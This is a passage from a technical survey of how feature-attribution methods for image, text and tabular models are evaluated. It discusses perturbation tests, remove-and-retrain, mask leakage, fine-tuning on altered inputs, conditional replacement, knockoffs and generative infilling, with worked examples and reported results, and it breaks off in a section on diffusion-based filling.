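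Both tests altered about 200 pixels per step. Selectivity replaced a square of 14 × 14 pixels, while pixel flipping replaced the highest-ranked pixels wherever they were. Altering compact patches seems to make the replacement value matter less. But selectivity was also one of the tests that gave the random map a good rank, so its rankings can be wrong even when they agree across replacement rules.

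The experiment with 40 versions offers better support. When the R-OMS score was high, the most-important-first rankings agreed completely. The network still recognised the altered images in these versions, so the replacement effect should have been relatively small. The agreement covers half a dozen methods on 100 photographs.

Møller and colleagues report that their ranking of attribution methods appears stable whether inputs are replaced with noise, zeros or blur. Ra-NEM ranked ahead of RISE, and RISE ahead of Integrated Gradients, under all three rules. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single classifier, and especially because Ra-NEM had trained with the same three kinds of replacement. RISE's lead over Integrated Gradients also shrank from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur, so a closer pair might have changed places.

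Another possible defence is that high scores do not come only from using the same replacement rule as the test. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with one rule and tested them with another. The worst mismatch lowered the combined score for Shapley values from 0.47 to 0.40, still above the 0.35 of LRP, the best method of any other kind. However, Shapley values measure the effect of removing regions, so they resemble the test even when the rules differ.

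The tests can also reject bad attributions. The fragmented maps that scored best on insertion scored poorly on deletion, and randomly assigned word scores ranked last on the corrected sufficiency test. In both cases, though, a companion test on the same models failed to reject the bad attributions. A researcher with only one of the two results could not tell whether it was correct.

Running the same test on a random ordering of the inputs takes little extra work and would have exposed several of the problems above. If a heat map scores no better than the random ordering, its score is no reason to trust it. But this doesn't prove that the map is wrong, because the random ordering may have scored well by damaging the whole picture.

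## Retraining or fine-tuning the model on altered inputs

If a network responds unpredictably to grey patches because it has never seen any, one remedy is to train it on pictures with grey patches, which makes the altered inputs part of its training distribution. Researchers have trained a new network for each attribution, trained one extra network to evaluate all attributions, and fine-tuned the original. The drawback of all three is that the test no longer runs on the model that the attribution describes.

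### Remove and retrain

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) gave the debate about out-of-distribution inputs its present form. Sara Hooker (not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch) and her colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53 percent. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network couldn't use it.

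Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), builds on this comparison:

1. Compute the attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, with the original labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.
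5. Repeat for other shares, from 10 to 90 percent.

Lower accuracy after retraining indicates a better attribution. On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a gradient variant called Guided Backprop all did worse than a random ranking, whatever share of the pixels was missing, and no better than a simple edge detector. These three methods had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad also did worse than random. Two related methods did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them over noisy copies of the input, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over those copies.

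Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which four carry information about the class. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until informative features were removed. They conclude that the test without retraining gave the wrong result.

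Their formula for the data allows a different conclusion. All 16 features share a random disturbance, so the 12 uninformative ones are suppressor variables. As in the earlier two-feature example, the model is linear and removing the suppressor variables does spoil its predictions, even though a new model can do without them.

### What a retrained model measures

The same gap is easier to see with duplicate features. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, $x_3$ is independent of them, and all three have mean 0 and variance 1. The target is $y = x_1 + 0.5x_3$, and the trained model is $f(x) = x_1 + 0.5x_3$, which ignores $x_2$. The table lists the mean squared error after replacing zero, one, two and three features with 0.

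| Ranking | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| correct: $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_2$ | 0, 1, 1.25, 1.25 | 0, 0, 0.25, 1.25 |
| wrong: $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 0, 1, 1, 1.25 | 0, 0, 1, 1.25 |

A good ranking should make the error rise early. The correct ranking scores better on this test with the original model, but the ranking that credits the unused copy scores better after retraining. Retraining also hides how much $f$ relies on $x_1$, because the new model gets the same value from $x_2$ and the error stays at 0 when $x_1$ is removed.

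Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original and that redundant features can mask each other. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. The table contains a counterexample, in which removing $x_2$ raises the retrained model's error from 0 to 1 although $f$ never used $x_2$. Hooker and colleagues also suggest testing many removal levels, because a sudden drop in accuracy reveals a group of redundant features. This would show that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are interchangeable, but not which of them the model uses.

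The attribution paper *GANMEX* (2020) argues that because ROAR scores a series of retrained models, it indicates the key features of the dataset more than those of the model being explained. ROAR may be the right test for a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease, but someone deciding whether to trust one network needs a different test.

### Class information in the shape of the mask

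Deleting pixels leaves a hole, and a retrained network can learn from the shape of the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use information theory to separate this mask leakage from the information in the remaining pixels. Let $M$ be the mask that marks the removed pixels, $\tilde{x}$ the altered image and $y$ the class. Then

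$$I(\tilde{x}; y) = \underbrace{I(\tilde{x}; y \mid M)}_{\text{remaining pixels}} + \underbrace{I(M; y)}_{\text{mask}} - \underbrace{I(M; y \mid \tilde{x})}_{\text{correction}}.$$

The left-hand side limits how well any retrained network can predict the class, so it represents the result of ROAR, which is supposed to measure only the information in the remaining pixels. The correction is the information about the class that the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If the removed pixels all have one conspicuous colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the correction is zero and everything the mask reveals about the class counts towards the result.

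In a small example adapted from theirs, each picture shows an object on a plain background, on the left or right with equal probability, and the network has to name the side. A correct attribution highlights the object, so ROAR paints it grey. A retrained network can then infer the side from the position of the grey patch and is right every time, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible score. In bits, the equation gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the patch matched the background perfectly, all the altered pictures would look alike and accuracy would drop to 50 percent. The mask would still carry one bit, but the correction would cancel it, so the equation would give 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

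The leak is large on real images too. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, as black-and-white patterns without pixel values. With masks from the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full images. Another small network identified the pixels with the fixed fill colour almost without error, so the correction must have been close to zero.

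Leakage has the opposite effect on a test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, because high accuracy counts as success in that test. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found an extreme case in L2X, an attribution method that jointly trains one network to select pixels and another to predict the class from them. With only one pixel selected per image, the two networks classified handwritten digits with 96 percent accuracy. Since the brightness of one pixel can't identify a digit, the selecting network had evidently classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues point out that a network retrained on such selections, as in ROAR, could learn the same code.

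### Filling the holes less visibly

To make the mask harder to see, Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6} \left( \text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours} \right) + \tfrac{1}{12} \left( \text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours} \right).$$

If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on one another, so a computer solves them together. Adding a little random noise keeps a network from recognising filled pixels as exact averages.

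Rong and colleagues compared this noisy linear imputation with a fixed colour on CIFAR-10, using eight attribution methods, all versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop. The table shows the rank correlations between the resulting rankings.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
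| with and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| with and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the fixed colour, smoothed Integrated Gradients ranked worst of four related methods if the most important pixels were removed first, and best if the least important were removed first. One would expect this pattern from an attribution whose masks reveal the class. With the new filling, smoothed Integrated Gradients ranked best in both orders.

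Since retraining now changed the rankings so little, Rong and colleagues dropped it. Their resulting test, remove and debias (ROAD), runs on the original network. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR. ROAD is therefore an ordinary perturbation test with a better replacement rule, and it avoids ROAR's main drawback, which is testing a different model.

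The gain in consistency is good evidence that leakage caused much of the earlier disagreement, but it doesn't show that the new ranking is correct, because two tests can agree by sharing a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports a bias that affects both ROAR and ROAD. Song and colleagues processed finished heat maps without using the network or the data, which cannot add information about the network, yet the ROAR scores often improved. They attribute this to a bias towards blurry masks. The bias probably arises because removing a compact region also removes a pixel's neighbours, which would have revealed its value. This would also fit Hooker and colleagues' observation that the two methods that did well removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. However, blurring can make a ranking more useful without adding information, for example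 by averaging out noise, so some of these improvements may be real.

### Why signed scores can do worse than random

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, offer another explanation for ROAR's most surprising result. Many attributions give negative scores to pixels that count against the class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so at 90 percent removal, the new network is trained on the lowest-scoring tenth of the pixels. These often have the strongest negative effects and can be highly informative. A random ranking leaves a random tenth, which may well be less informative.

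Even parts of the object itself can get negative attributions. Suppose a network gives two species of bird a probability of 50 percent each, and a patch of wing then adds 1 to the logit of the correct species and 2 to the logit of the other. The probability of the correct species drops to 27 percent, so the wing gets a negative attribution, although it is evidence for a bird of some kind. A network retrained on pictures that show little but the wing can use it to recognise the species.

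An older result supports this account. Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods, which removes the signs, and all three went from worse than random to slightly better than random. Squaring alone did not explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and remove the rest. They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, in which the original network trains a little further on altered images. In the fastest version, they train only the last layer, which converts the network's internal features into class scores. They estimate this is about 100 times faster than retraining, and it leaves most of the original network unchanged.

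With 90 percent of the pixels removed, ROAR again scored plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients worse than the random ranking on three small datasets. Integrated Gradients came first in all the versions that keep the top pixels. Cai and colleagues treat this as a success because they expected Integrated Gradients to win for theoretical reasons. One of those reasons is that Integrated Gradients measures each pixel against the same reference value that the test uses for removal, so the result may only reflect an assumption shared by the method and the test.

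On ImageNet, they measured how much more accurate the fine-tuned network is when an attribution's top pixels are kept than when they are removed, averaged over removal levels. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on a ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on a Swin transformer, where a smoothed version scored 30.1. This time they blamed the attribution method for the low score and suggested plausible reasons, such as opposing effects that cancel along its straight path. They may be right, but an expectation that can fail this way is a weak standard for validating a test. Mask leakage also helps an attribution's score when the top pixels are kept.

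### One evaluation model with random masks

A network can learn a code only if the masks in its training data depend on the class. Jethani and colleagues therefore proposed EVAL-X, a single evaluation model that trains on random masks and then serves for every attribution. During training, each feature of each input disappears with a probability of one half, regardless of the input, and the model learns to predict the class from what is left:

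$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x, y} \, \mathbb{E}_r \left[ \log q(y \mid m(x, r)) \right].$$

Here $r$ is the random mask, and $m(x, r)$ is the input with the hidden features replaced by a special value. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, $q$ approaches the true probability of the class given the visible features. A single pixel selected by L2X would then be nearly useless for predicting the digit, because its position was unrelated to the digit during training.

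Random masks remove learned codes but not every effect of the mask. In the left–right example, the evaluation model would still predict the correct side after the object is masked, because an object that isn't visible anywhere must be behind the mask. This inference from the visible pixels is valid, so a correct attribution can fail a deletion test even with a perfect evaluation model.

One can also train the evaluation model to reproduce the original network's outputs instead of the true labels. Its output then approximates the network's average output over all real inputs that share the visible features. This average is the reference point used earlier to separate information loss from the replacement effect. Like the information loss, the result is the same whether the original network uses $x_1$ or its exact copy $x_2$.

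*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) describes a leak that random masks don't remove. Most attribution methods explain one class at a time, and researchers often choose the true class, so the attribution can leave out evidence against that class. In the paper's example, a patient has a 55 percent chance of returning to hospital, given a discharge summary that says the patient "denies chest pain". An explanation that leaves out "denies" might raise the apparent chance to 80 percent. If the patient did return, the shortened summary predicts the outcome better than the complete one, and the attribution scores well because it was computed using the true class.

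Explaining the predicted class instead of the true one stops this leak on average, but can still make the prediction look more certain than it is. The paper recommends attributions designed to preserve the probabilities of all classes.

### Fine-tuning with matched removal

EVAL-X must handle masks of every size, but *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) limits their size. It fine-tunes a copy of the original model on inputs with up to a share $\beta$ of the features randomly removed, and then removes no more than that share in the test. The random masks don't depend on any attribution, so one fine-tuned copy is enough to test all the attributions.

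At test time, they don't remove everything that an attribution marks as important. If it marks $s$ of the $d$ features, they remove a random selection of

$$\min(\alpha s, \; \beta d)$$

features from those $s$, where $\alpha$ is a chosen fraction. Take an image with 1,000 pixels, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If the attribution marks 100 pixels, the test removes 50 of them. If it marks 600, the test removes 100 instead of 300, because the model never saw more than 100 missing pixels during fine-tuning. The score is the resulting drop in accuracy. A second version removes features from the unmarked part, where a good attribution should cause only a small drop.

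Zheng and colleagues checked the test by replacing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of an established attribution with noise. A version with less noise should always score better than one with more. The table shows the rank correlation between this known order and each test's ranking when the important pixels are removed, with signs adjusted so that 1 is perfect. R-Fidelity, an earlier test, also removes a random part of the marked pixels, but without fine-tuning or the upper limit.

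| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary removal and ROAR ranked the six versions almost exactly backwards, giving noisier versions better scores. Random maps also did well in the experiment by Stassin and colleagues, and scattered damage may be the cause here too. R-Fidelity matches F-Fidelity in three of the four columns, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from removing fewer pixels. Fine-tuning and the limit made a clear difference only in the hardest case, and even there the order was not perfect. When the tests removed the unimportant pixels instead, all four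 ranked the versions correctly in every column.

For text, ordinary removal already put the six versions in the right order, and Zheng and colleagues recommend this simpler test when a model handles missing inputs well. On boiler sensor readings, F-Fidelity did better on one of the two tasks. When the unimportant readings were removed, its correlation with the known order was 0.86, compared with 0.22 for ordinary removal and 0.36 for ROAR.

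This check is stricter than comparing two tests with each other, because the right order is known. But it only shows whether a test can detect added noise. Researchers usually want to compare two clean-looking heat maps from different methods, which may differ in how they divide credit between related features.

Fine-tuning can distort that comparison. Suppose a model reads only the first of two identical thermometers. If the first reading is sometimes missing during fine-tuning, a flexible model will learn to use the second one instead. Removing either reading alone then has no effect on the fine-tuned copy, even though the original model depends entirely on the first. F-Fidelity's light fine-tuning probably changes a model less than ROAR's training from scratch, but the check on noisy attributions would not reveal such a shift.

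### Training the model itself on incomplete inputs

The mismatch between altered inputs and training data disappears if the model in use has already trained on incomplete inputs. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) do this for text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They add a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words.

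They also disagree with Sara Hooker and colleagues about what is wrong with unfamiliar inputs. They argue that when a given trained model's confidence falls, the replaced features are clearly the cause, and that asking how it would have responded if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model. In their view, the problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. If a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, for example, a test might replace the word with a mask token. The token never occurred in that training, so the model's answer to it depends largely on its starting weights and other arbitrary settings. Any importance score calculated from that answer therefore depends on those settings too.

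Training on incomplete texts lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. On one dataset, where the model judges how two sentences are related, it raised accuracy on texts with randomly removed words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between replacement rules, such as mask tokens, zeros and deletion.

The new training also changed the test scores. Hase and colleagues ran a random search that tries many sets of words for each text and keeps the set with the best score. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the search's comprehensiveness was 55.8 points with the ordinary model and 31.6 with the one that had the new training. They conclude that extreme scores are easier to find when the altered texts are unfamiliar to the model. Part of the drop could also reflect a real change in the model, because training on texts with missing words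 may spread its reliance over more words, so that removing any one set does less harm.

In that case, the lower score is right for the new model. If the model has learned to use both thermometers, neither one is indispensable. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the random starting weights may still have some influence. The larger limitation is that developers have to choose this kind of training before they release the model, so it doesn't help an auditor examining a finished one.

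## Replacing features with realistic values

An auditor who can't retrain a model can still choose replacement values that make each altered row or image resemble one the model might really receive. For a single feature, this means conditional replacement, where the new value takes the other features into account. Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation as one alternative to ordinary shuffling.

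### What a conditional draw changes

In the earlier Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.9, suppose the function is $f(x) = x_1$ and the original input has $x_2 = 1$. Marginal replacement puts $x_1$ below −1 in 16 percent of draws. Conditional replacement draws $x_1$ from a Gaussian with mean 0.9 and variance 0.19, so only about 1 draw in 150,000 falls below −1.

The importance was only 0.38 earlier, compared with 2 for shuffling, because this distribution is narrow. The original value and its replacement are two independent draws from it, so their mean squared difference is twice its variance, or 2 × 0.19. The importance falls to 0.04 at a correlation of 0.99, and to 0 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact duplicates, because $x_2$ then determines $x_1$.

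The main drawback of conditional replacement is that it can assign zero importance to a feature the model relies on when another feature duplicates it. Suppose the duplicates are the two thermometers from earlier and the model uses only the first. Replacing the first reading has no effect because the replacement always equals the original. Replacing the second has no effect because the model never uses it. Both get an importance of zero, and a developer who deleted both columns for that reason would remove the temperature reading the model depends on.

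Replacing both thermometers together solves the problem in this case, since no other feature duplicates the pair and its importance is 2. But this requires knowing which features can stand in for one another, which may be easy with two thermometers and is hard with 50,176 pixels that each resemble their neighbours.

### Shuffling only the unpredictable part

The formula for the conditional distribution is unknown for real data, so Aaron Fisher and colleagues proposed a simple approximation in 2019. They predict $x_j$ from the other features, shuffle the prediction errors (the residuals) among the rows, and add each shuffled residual to the prediction for its new row. Each row keeps the part of $x_j$ that its other features predict, and only the residual changes.

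The weakness is that a residual from one row may not fit another. Borgonovo and colleagues show this with two strongly correlated features that both lie between 0 and 1. Some of the new points fall outside that range. Their remedy is to shuffle the residuals on a different scale:

1. Replace every value in a column with its normal score, which is the value at the same quantile of a standard Gaussian distribution. The median becomes 0, for example, and the 95th percentile becomes 1.64.
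2. Use a flexible regression to predict the normal score $z_j$ from the normal scores of the other features.
3. Subtract the prediction from $z_j$ to get the residual.
4. Shuffle the residuals among the rows.
5. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for its new row.
6. Convert the result back to the original units through the quantiles of the column.

For example, let both features be uniform between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between their normal scores. A row with $x_2 = 0.95$ receives the residual of a row with $x_1 = 0.69$ and $x_2 = 0.5$.

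| | Original units | Normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Residual of the other row | 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 | 0.50 − 0 = 0.50 |
| Prediction for this row | 0.91 | 1.48 |
| Sum | 1.10 | 1.98 |
| New $x_1$ | 1.10, which is impossible | 0.98 |

The last step can only return values within the range of the column, so no feature takes an impossible value on its own. Whether the combination of values is realistic depends on the data. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that it is when the data have a Gaussian copula. A copula describes how features depend on one another, regardless of how each one is distributed. It is Gaussian if the normal scores of the columns follow a joint Gaussian distribution. In that case the residuals have the same spread in every row and don't depend on the other features, so moving them between rows keeps the combinations realistic.

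The proposition calls the new table an "independent copy" of the old one. That is too strong, because each new value still depends on the other features in its row. But the rows do follow the training distribution when one column is replaced and the rest are left unchanged, which is all that permutation importance requires.

Many tables don't have a Gaussian copula. For example, if $x_2 = x_1^2$ and $x_2$ is 4, $x_1$ must be 2 or −2, but the regression predicts their average, 0. Adding a small residual from another row then gives an $x_1$ near 0 alongside an $x_2$ of 4.

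Yes-or-no columns cause similar trouble. In the earlier example, 20 of 500 women are pregnant, so the prediction for a woman is 0.04 and the residual of a pregnant woman is 0.96. Adding that residual to a man's prediction of 0 gives him a value of 0.96, close to the 1 that means pregnant. Normal scores don't prevent this, because about half of the 20 large residuals would still go to men.

### Knockoffs, for changing several columns at once

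Conditional draws are also unsuitable for tests that alter many features, at least if each draw depends only on the original values. In the Gaussian example, drawing a new $x_1$ given the old $x_2$ and a new $x_2$ given the old $x_1$ gives the new columns a correlation of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ instead of 0.9.

Knockoffs, which Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015 for selecting variables, avoid this. A knockoff is an artificial copy $\tilde{x}_j$ of a feature. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2021) gives the two conditions that a set of knockoffs must meet. First, swapping any subset of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. Second, the knockoffs must add no information about the target once the real features are known, which is guaranteed if they are made without using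 the target.

Under the first condition, rows still follow the training distribution after a test replaces any column or group of columns with their knockoffs. An exact copy of the data would also meet both conditions, but replacing a feature with itself tests nothing, so a good knockoff is as weakly correlated with its original as the first condition allows.

That limit can be restrictive. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9 and both knockoffs are treated alike, the correlation between a feature and its knockoff can't fall below 0.8. The mean squared change for $f(x) = x_1$ is then 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.40, close to the 0.38 for conditional draws. If the two features are duplicates, each knockoff must equal its original, so replacing a feature with its knockoff doesn't change the output, as with conditional draws.

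Borgonovo and colleagues combine the two ideas by converting the columns to normal scores, generating Gaussian knockoffs and converting these back. This method also has a guarantee for data with a Gaussian copula.

### Accumulated local effects

Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu took a different approach in 2020 with accumulated local effects (ALE), which moves a feature only a short distance. They divide the range of feature $j$ into intervals with boundaries $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$. For each row in an interval, they set $x_j$ to the upper boundary and then to the lower one and take the difference between the two outputs. The effect up to a value $x$ is the sum of the average differences:

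$$\text{ALE}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \text{ in interval } k} \left( f(z_k, x_{-j}^{(i)}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{-j}^{(i)}) \right).$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of rows in interval $k$, and $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$. If an interval runs from 190 to 200 cm, the calculation uses only people of about that height, with their real weights, so it never creates a two-metre person who weighs 30 kg.

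Ranking features requires a single number for each, but ALE gives a curve. Borgonovo and colleagues propose two indices. The first is half the mean squared difference between the model's outputs at the two boundaries of an interval. For $f(x) = x_1$ and intervals of width $h$, this is $h^2/2$, which is 0.005 for ten intervals between 0 and 1 and 0.00005 for a hundred. A finer grid therefore keeps the surrogate inputs closer to the data but makes the feature look less important. The second index divides each difference by the interval's width before squaring, so it measures how steep the function is.

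Measuring steepness helps where conditional draws fail. If the model reads only the first thermometer, the steepness index gives credit to that thermometer and none to the other. But even a short step off the line $x_1 = x_2$ leaves the training distribution, so the index still depends on which function training happened to produce. The index for $x_1$ is 100 times as large when the function is $10x_1 - 9x_2$ as when it is $x_1$.

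### Results on simulated data and on house prices

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, the correct importance of each under conditional replacement is about 0.03 instead of 0.17. Both then rank below $x_7$, which has an importance of 0.04 even though its coefficient is half as large as theirs.

| Method | Linear model and neural network | Random forest |
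|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay near 0.17 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise further |
| Residual shuffling with normal scores | close to the conditional values | closer, but more variable |
| Gaussian knockoffs | close to the conditional values | more variable |

The ALE indices did worse by this standard. The first was far from the correct values and ranked the features differently. Borgonovo and colleagues concede that extrapolation still affects it. The second gave $x_1$ to $x_5$ equal importance, as if none of them were correlated.

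Two things limit what the simulation proves. The data have a Gaussian copula by construction, so they meet the condition of the guarantee exactly. And not every difference between the first row and the others is an extrapolation error. The linear model gives sensible outputs on shuffled rows, so its 0.17 correctly describes how much the function depends on $x_1$, while 0.03 describes how much it depends on the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ can't supply. Only the forest's further rise needs another explanation. (Hooker and Mentch saw their neural networks overrate the two features as well. The networks in the new study fitted the data almost as well as the linear model did, which may be why they didn't.)

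The results on real data show more clearly how bad the extrapolation can be. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted several models to 506 records of Boston-area house prices, including a linear regression that also included the products of pairs of features. Shuffling the column for land zoned for large lots raised that regression's mean squared error by about 220. Predicting the average price for every house would give an error of only about 84, so losing the information in one column can't explain most of the increase. Residual shuffling on normal scores raised the error by 0.72.

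Shapley values had the same problem. The regression predicted a price of $6,000 for a house worth $8,800. The property tax rate received a SHAP value of $448,000 for that prediction, and one of the surrogate inputs used to calculate that value had a predicted price of minus $1 million.

Extrapolation did little harm to the random forest this time, because a forest can only average prices from its training data, while a product of two features can become enormous when their values form an unusual pair. The kind of model harmed most therefore depends partly on the data. As a quick check, Borgonovo and colleagues suggest plotting the model's predictions on the altered rows next to its ordinary predictions. A long tail of absurd prices reveals the problem even when the correct prices are unknown.

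Knockoffs lowered the 220 only to 54. The two methods should nearly agree if the data have a Gaussian copula, so the gap between 54 and 0.72 suggests that the data don't have one. The zoning column is zero for most records, so its normal scores fit a Gaussian curve poorly.

### Sampling pixels from their surroundings

For photographs, the conditional distribution is far too complex for a regression on normal scores, so researchers use generative models, which are networks that learn to produce realistic images. The generator that Yi and colleagues use for their attribution method predicts a patch of 8 × 8 pixels from the 24 × 24 area around it. They draw several versions of the patch and average the classifier's outputs:

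$$f(x \text{ without patch } i) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f\left(x_{-i}, \tilde{x}_i^{(n)}\right).$$

Yi and colleagues sample fillings because a single one can mislead, however realistic it looks. Suppose the visible part of a picture leaves a 70 percent chance of a dog and a 30 percent chance of a cat. A generator that always draws the likeliest animal would produce a dog every time, and the classifier would give "dog" a probability near 1. Each picture would look realistic, but none would show a cat, so together they would not follow the conditional distribution. Yi and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method by Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues, whose generator gives the same filling every time.

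Replacing features with realistic values still leaves a milder form of the duplicate problem. Yi and colleagues point out that a pixel gets a high score only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict, and that single pixels are very easy to predict from their neighbours, so they replace patches instead. The best-looking patch size varied from picture to picture, so the user has to choose how much of the object to replace at once.

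Popescu and colleagues see the same weakness in generative filling generally. They argue that it reduces false positives but can cause false negatives by restoring content that closely resembles the original. For handwritten digits, they instead tried knockoffs made with a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs it. With a code of 16 numbers the knockoffs were poor, which they attribute to overfitting. A code of 5 numbers gave a better balance between changing the pixels and keeping the classifier's output high.

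A high output is a doubtful sign that an image is realistic, because it could also mean that the evidence for the digit is still there. A true knockoff also has to stay close to its original wherever the neighbouring pixels determine a pixel's value, which limits how much the method can reduce the resemblance.

### Drawing a rival class into the picture

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) describes a test that covers between 10 and 50 percent of a photograph, starting with the highest-ranked patches. The image generator Stable Diffusion then fills the covered area, using the name of the classifier's second-ranked class as its prompt. If the classifier's answer changes to that class, the attribution scores a point, weighted by a factor explained below. A change to any other class counts as a failure.

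The restriction is meant to exclude meaningless changes. When Cohen and colleagues deleted or blurred random pixels, the prediction often changed even though most of the picture was still visible. The wrong answers under the older replacement rules included "jigsaw puzzle" and "fountain".

They also measured how well each test separates real attributions from random maps. They rescaled each test's scores to run from 0 to 1, then took the distance between the average attribution and the random map.

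| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Rival class | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The older rules often failed to distinguish valid attributions from random ones. On a vision transformer, the new test lost most of its advantage over using the average colour, scoring 0.57 against 0.54, but deletion scored only 0.19.

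The comparison is less decisive than it looks in the table. The formula uses the absolute distance, so a test that scored random maps far higher than real ones would also get a high value. More importantly, the weight in the new test may favour real attributions. After a successful change, Cohen and colleagues run the attribution method again on the new picture, for the new class. The weight is the share of the new map's top pixels that lie in the repainted area or among the original top pixels for that class.

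They intended this to confirm that the repainting caused the change. But if the random map is redrawn each time, its weight at 10 percent coverage averages $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, whatever the classifier does, while a map that always highlights the centre gets the full weight of 1. Cohen and colleagues report that the methods lie closer together without the weight, so part of the separation comes from the weight itself.

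The new test also changed the ranking on the convolutional networks: Grad-CAM or FullGrad now came first, instead of SmoothGrad, which had led under the older rules. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps benefit from unrealistic images, which would fit the earlier results on random maps. However, their test reduces every map to patches of 16 × 16 pixels, because Stable Diffusion can't fill scattered single pixels well, and using patches probably helps methods with coarse maps.

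To support its ranking, the paper reports a study in which 22 people saw pairs of heat maps on which the old and new tests disagreed. They overwhelmingly preferred the map that the new test scored higher. This is evidence that people find those maps plausible, which the paper treats as a separate goal. A classifier may rely on something that people find implausible.

A more basic difficulty is that the test deliberately adds evidence. The prediction may change because the old evidence is gone or because the new drawing is convincing. If a heat map highlights an empty patch of sky, the generator can draw a second bird there. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50 percent because larger gaps often lead the generator to add another object. They also exclude images whose second-ranked class Stable Diffusion can't draw recognisably. For ResNet-50, 661 of the 1,000 classes passed that check.

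### Filling the gap without new evidence

In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the generator from adding evidence. Their test, FUD, keeps the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest and then records the classifier's confidence. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images step by step, generates the replacement pixels. At each step it estimates the score $\nabla_x \log P(x)$, the direction in which a small change makes the image more typical of the training data.

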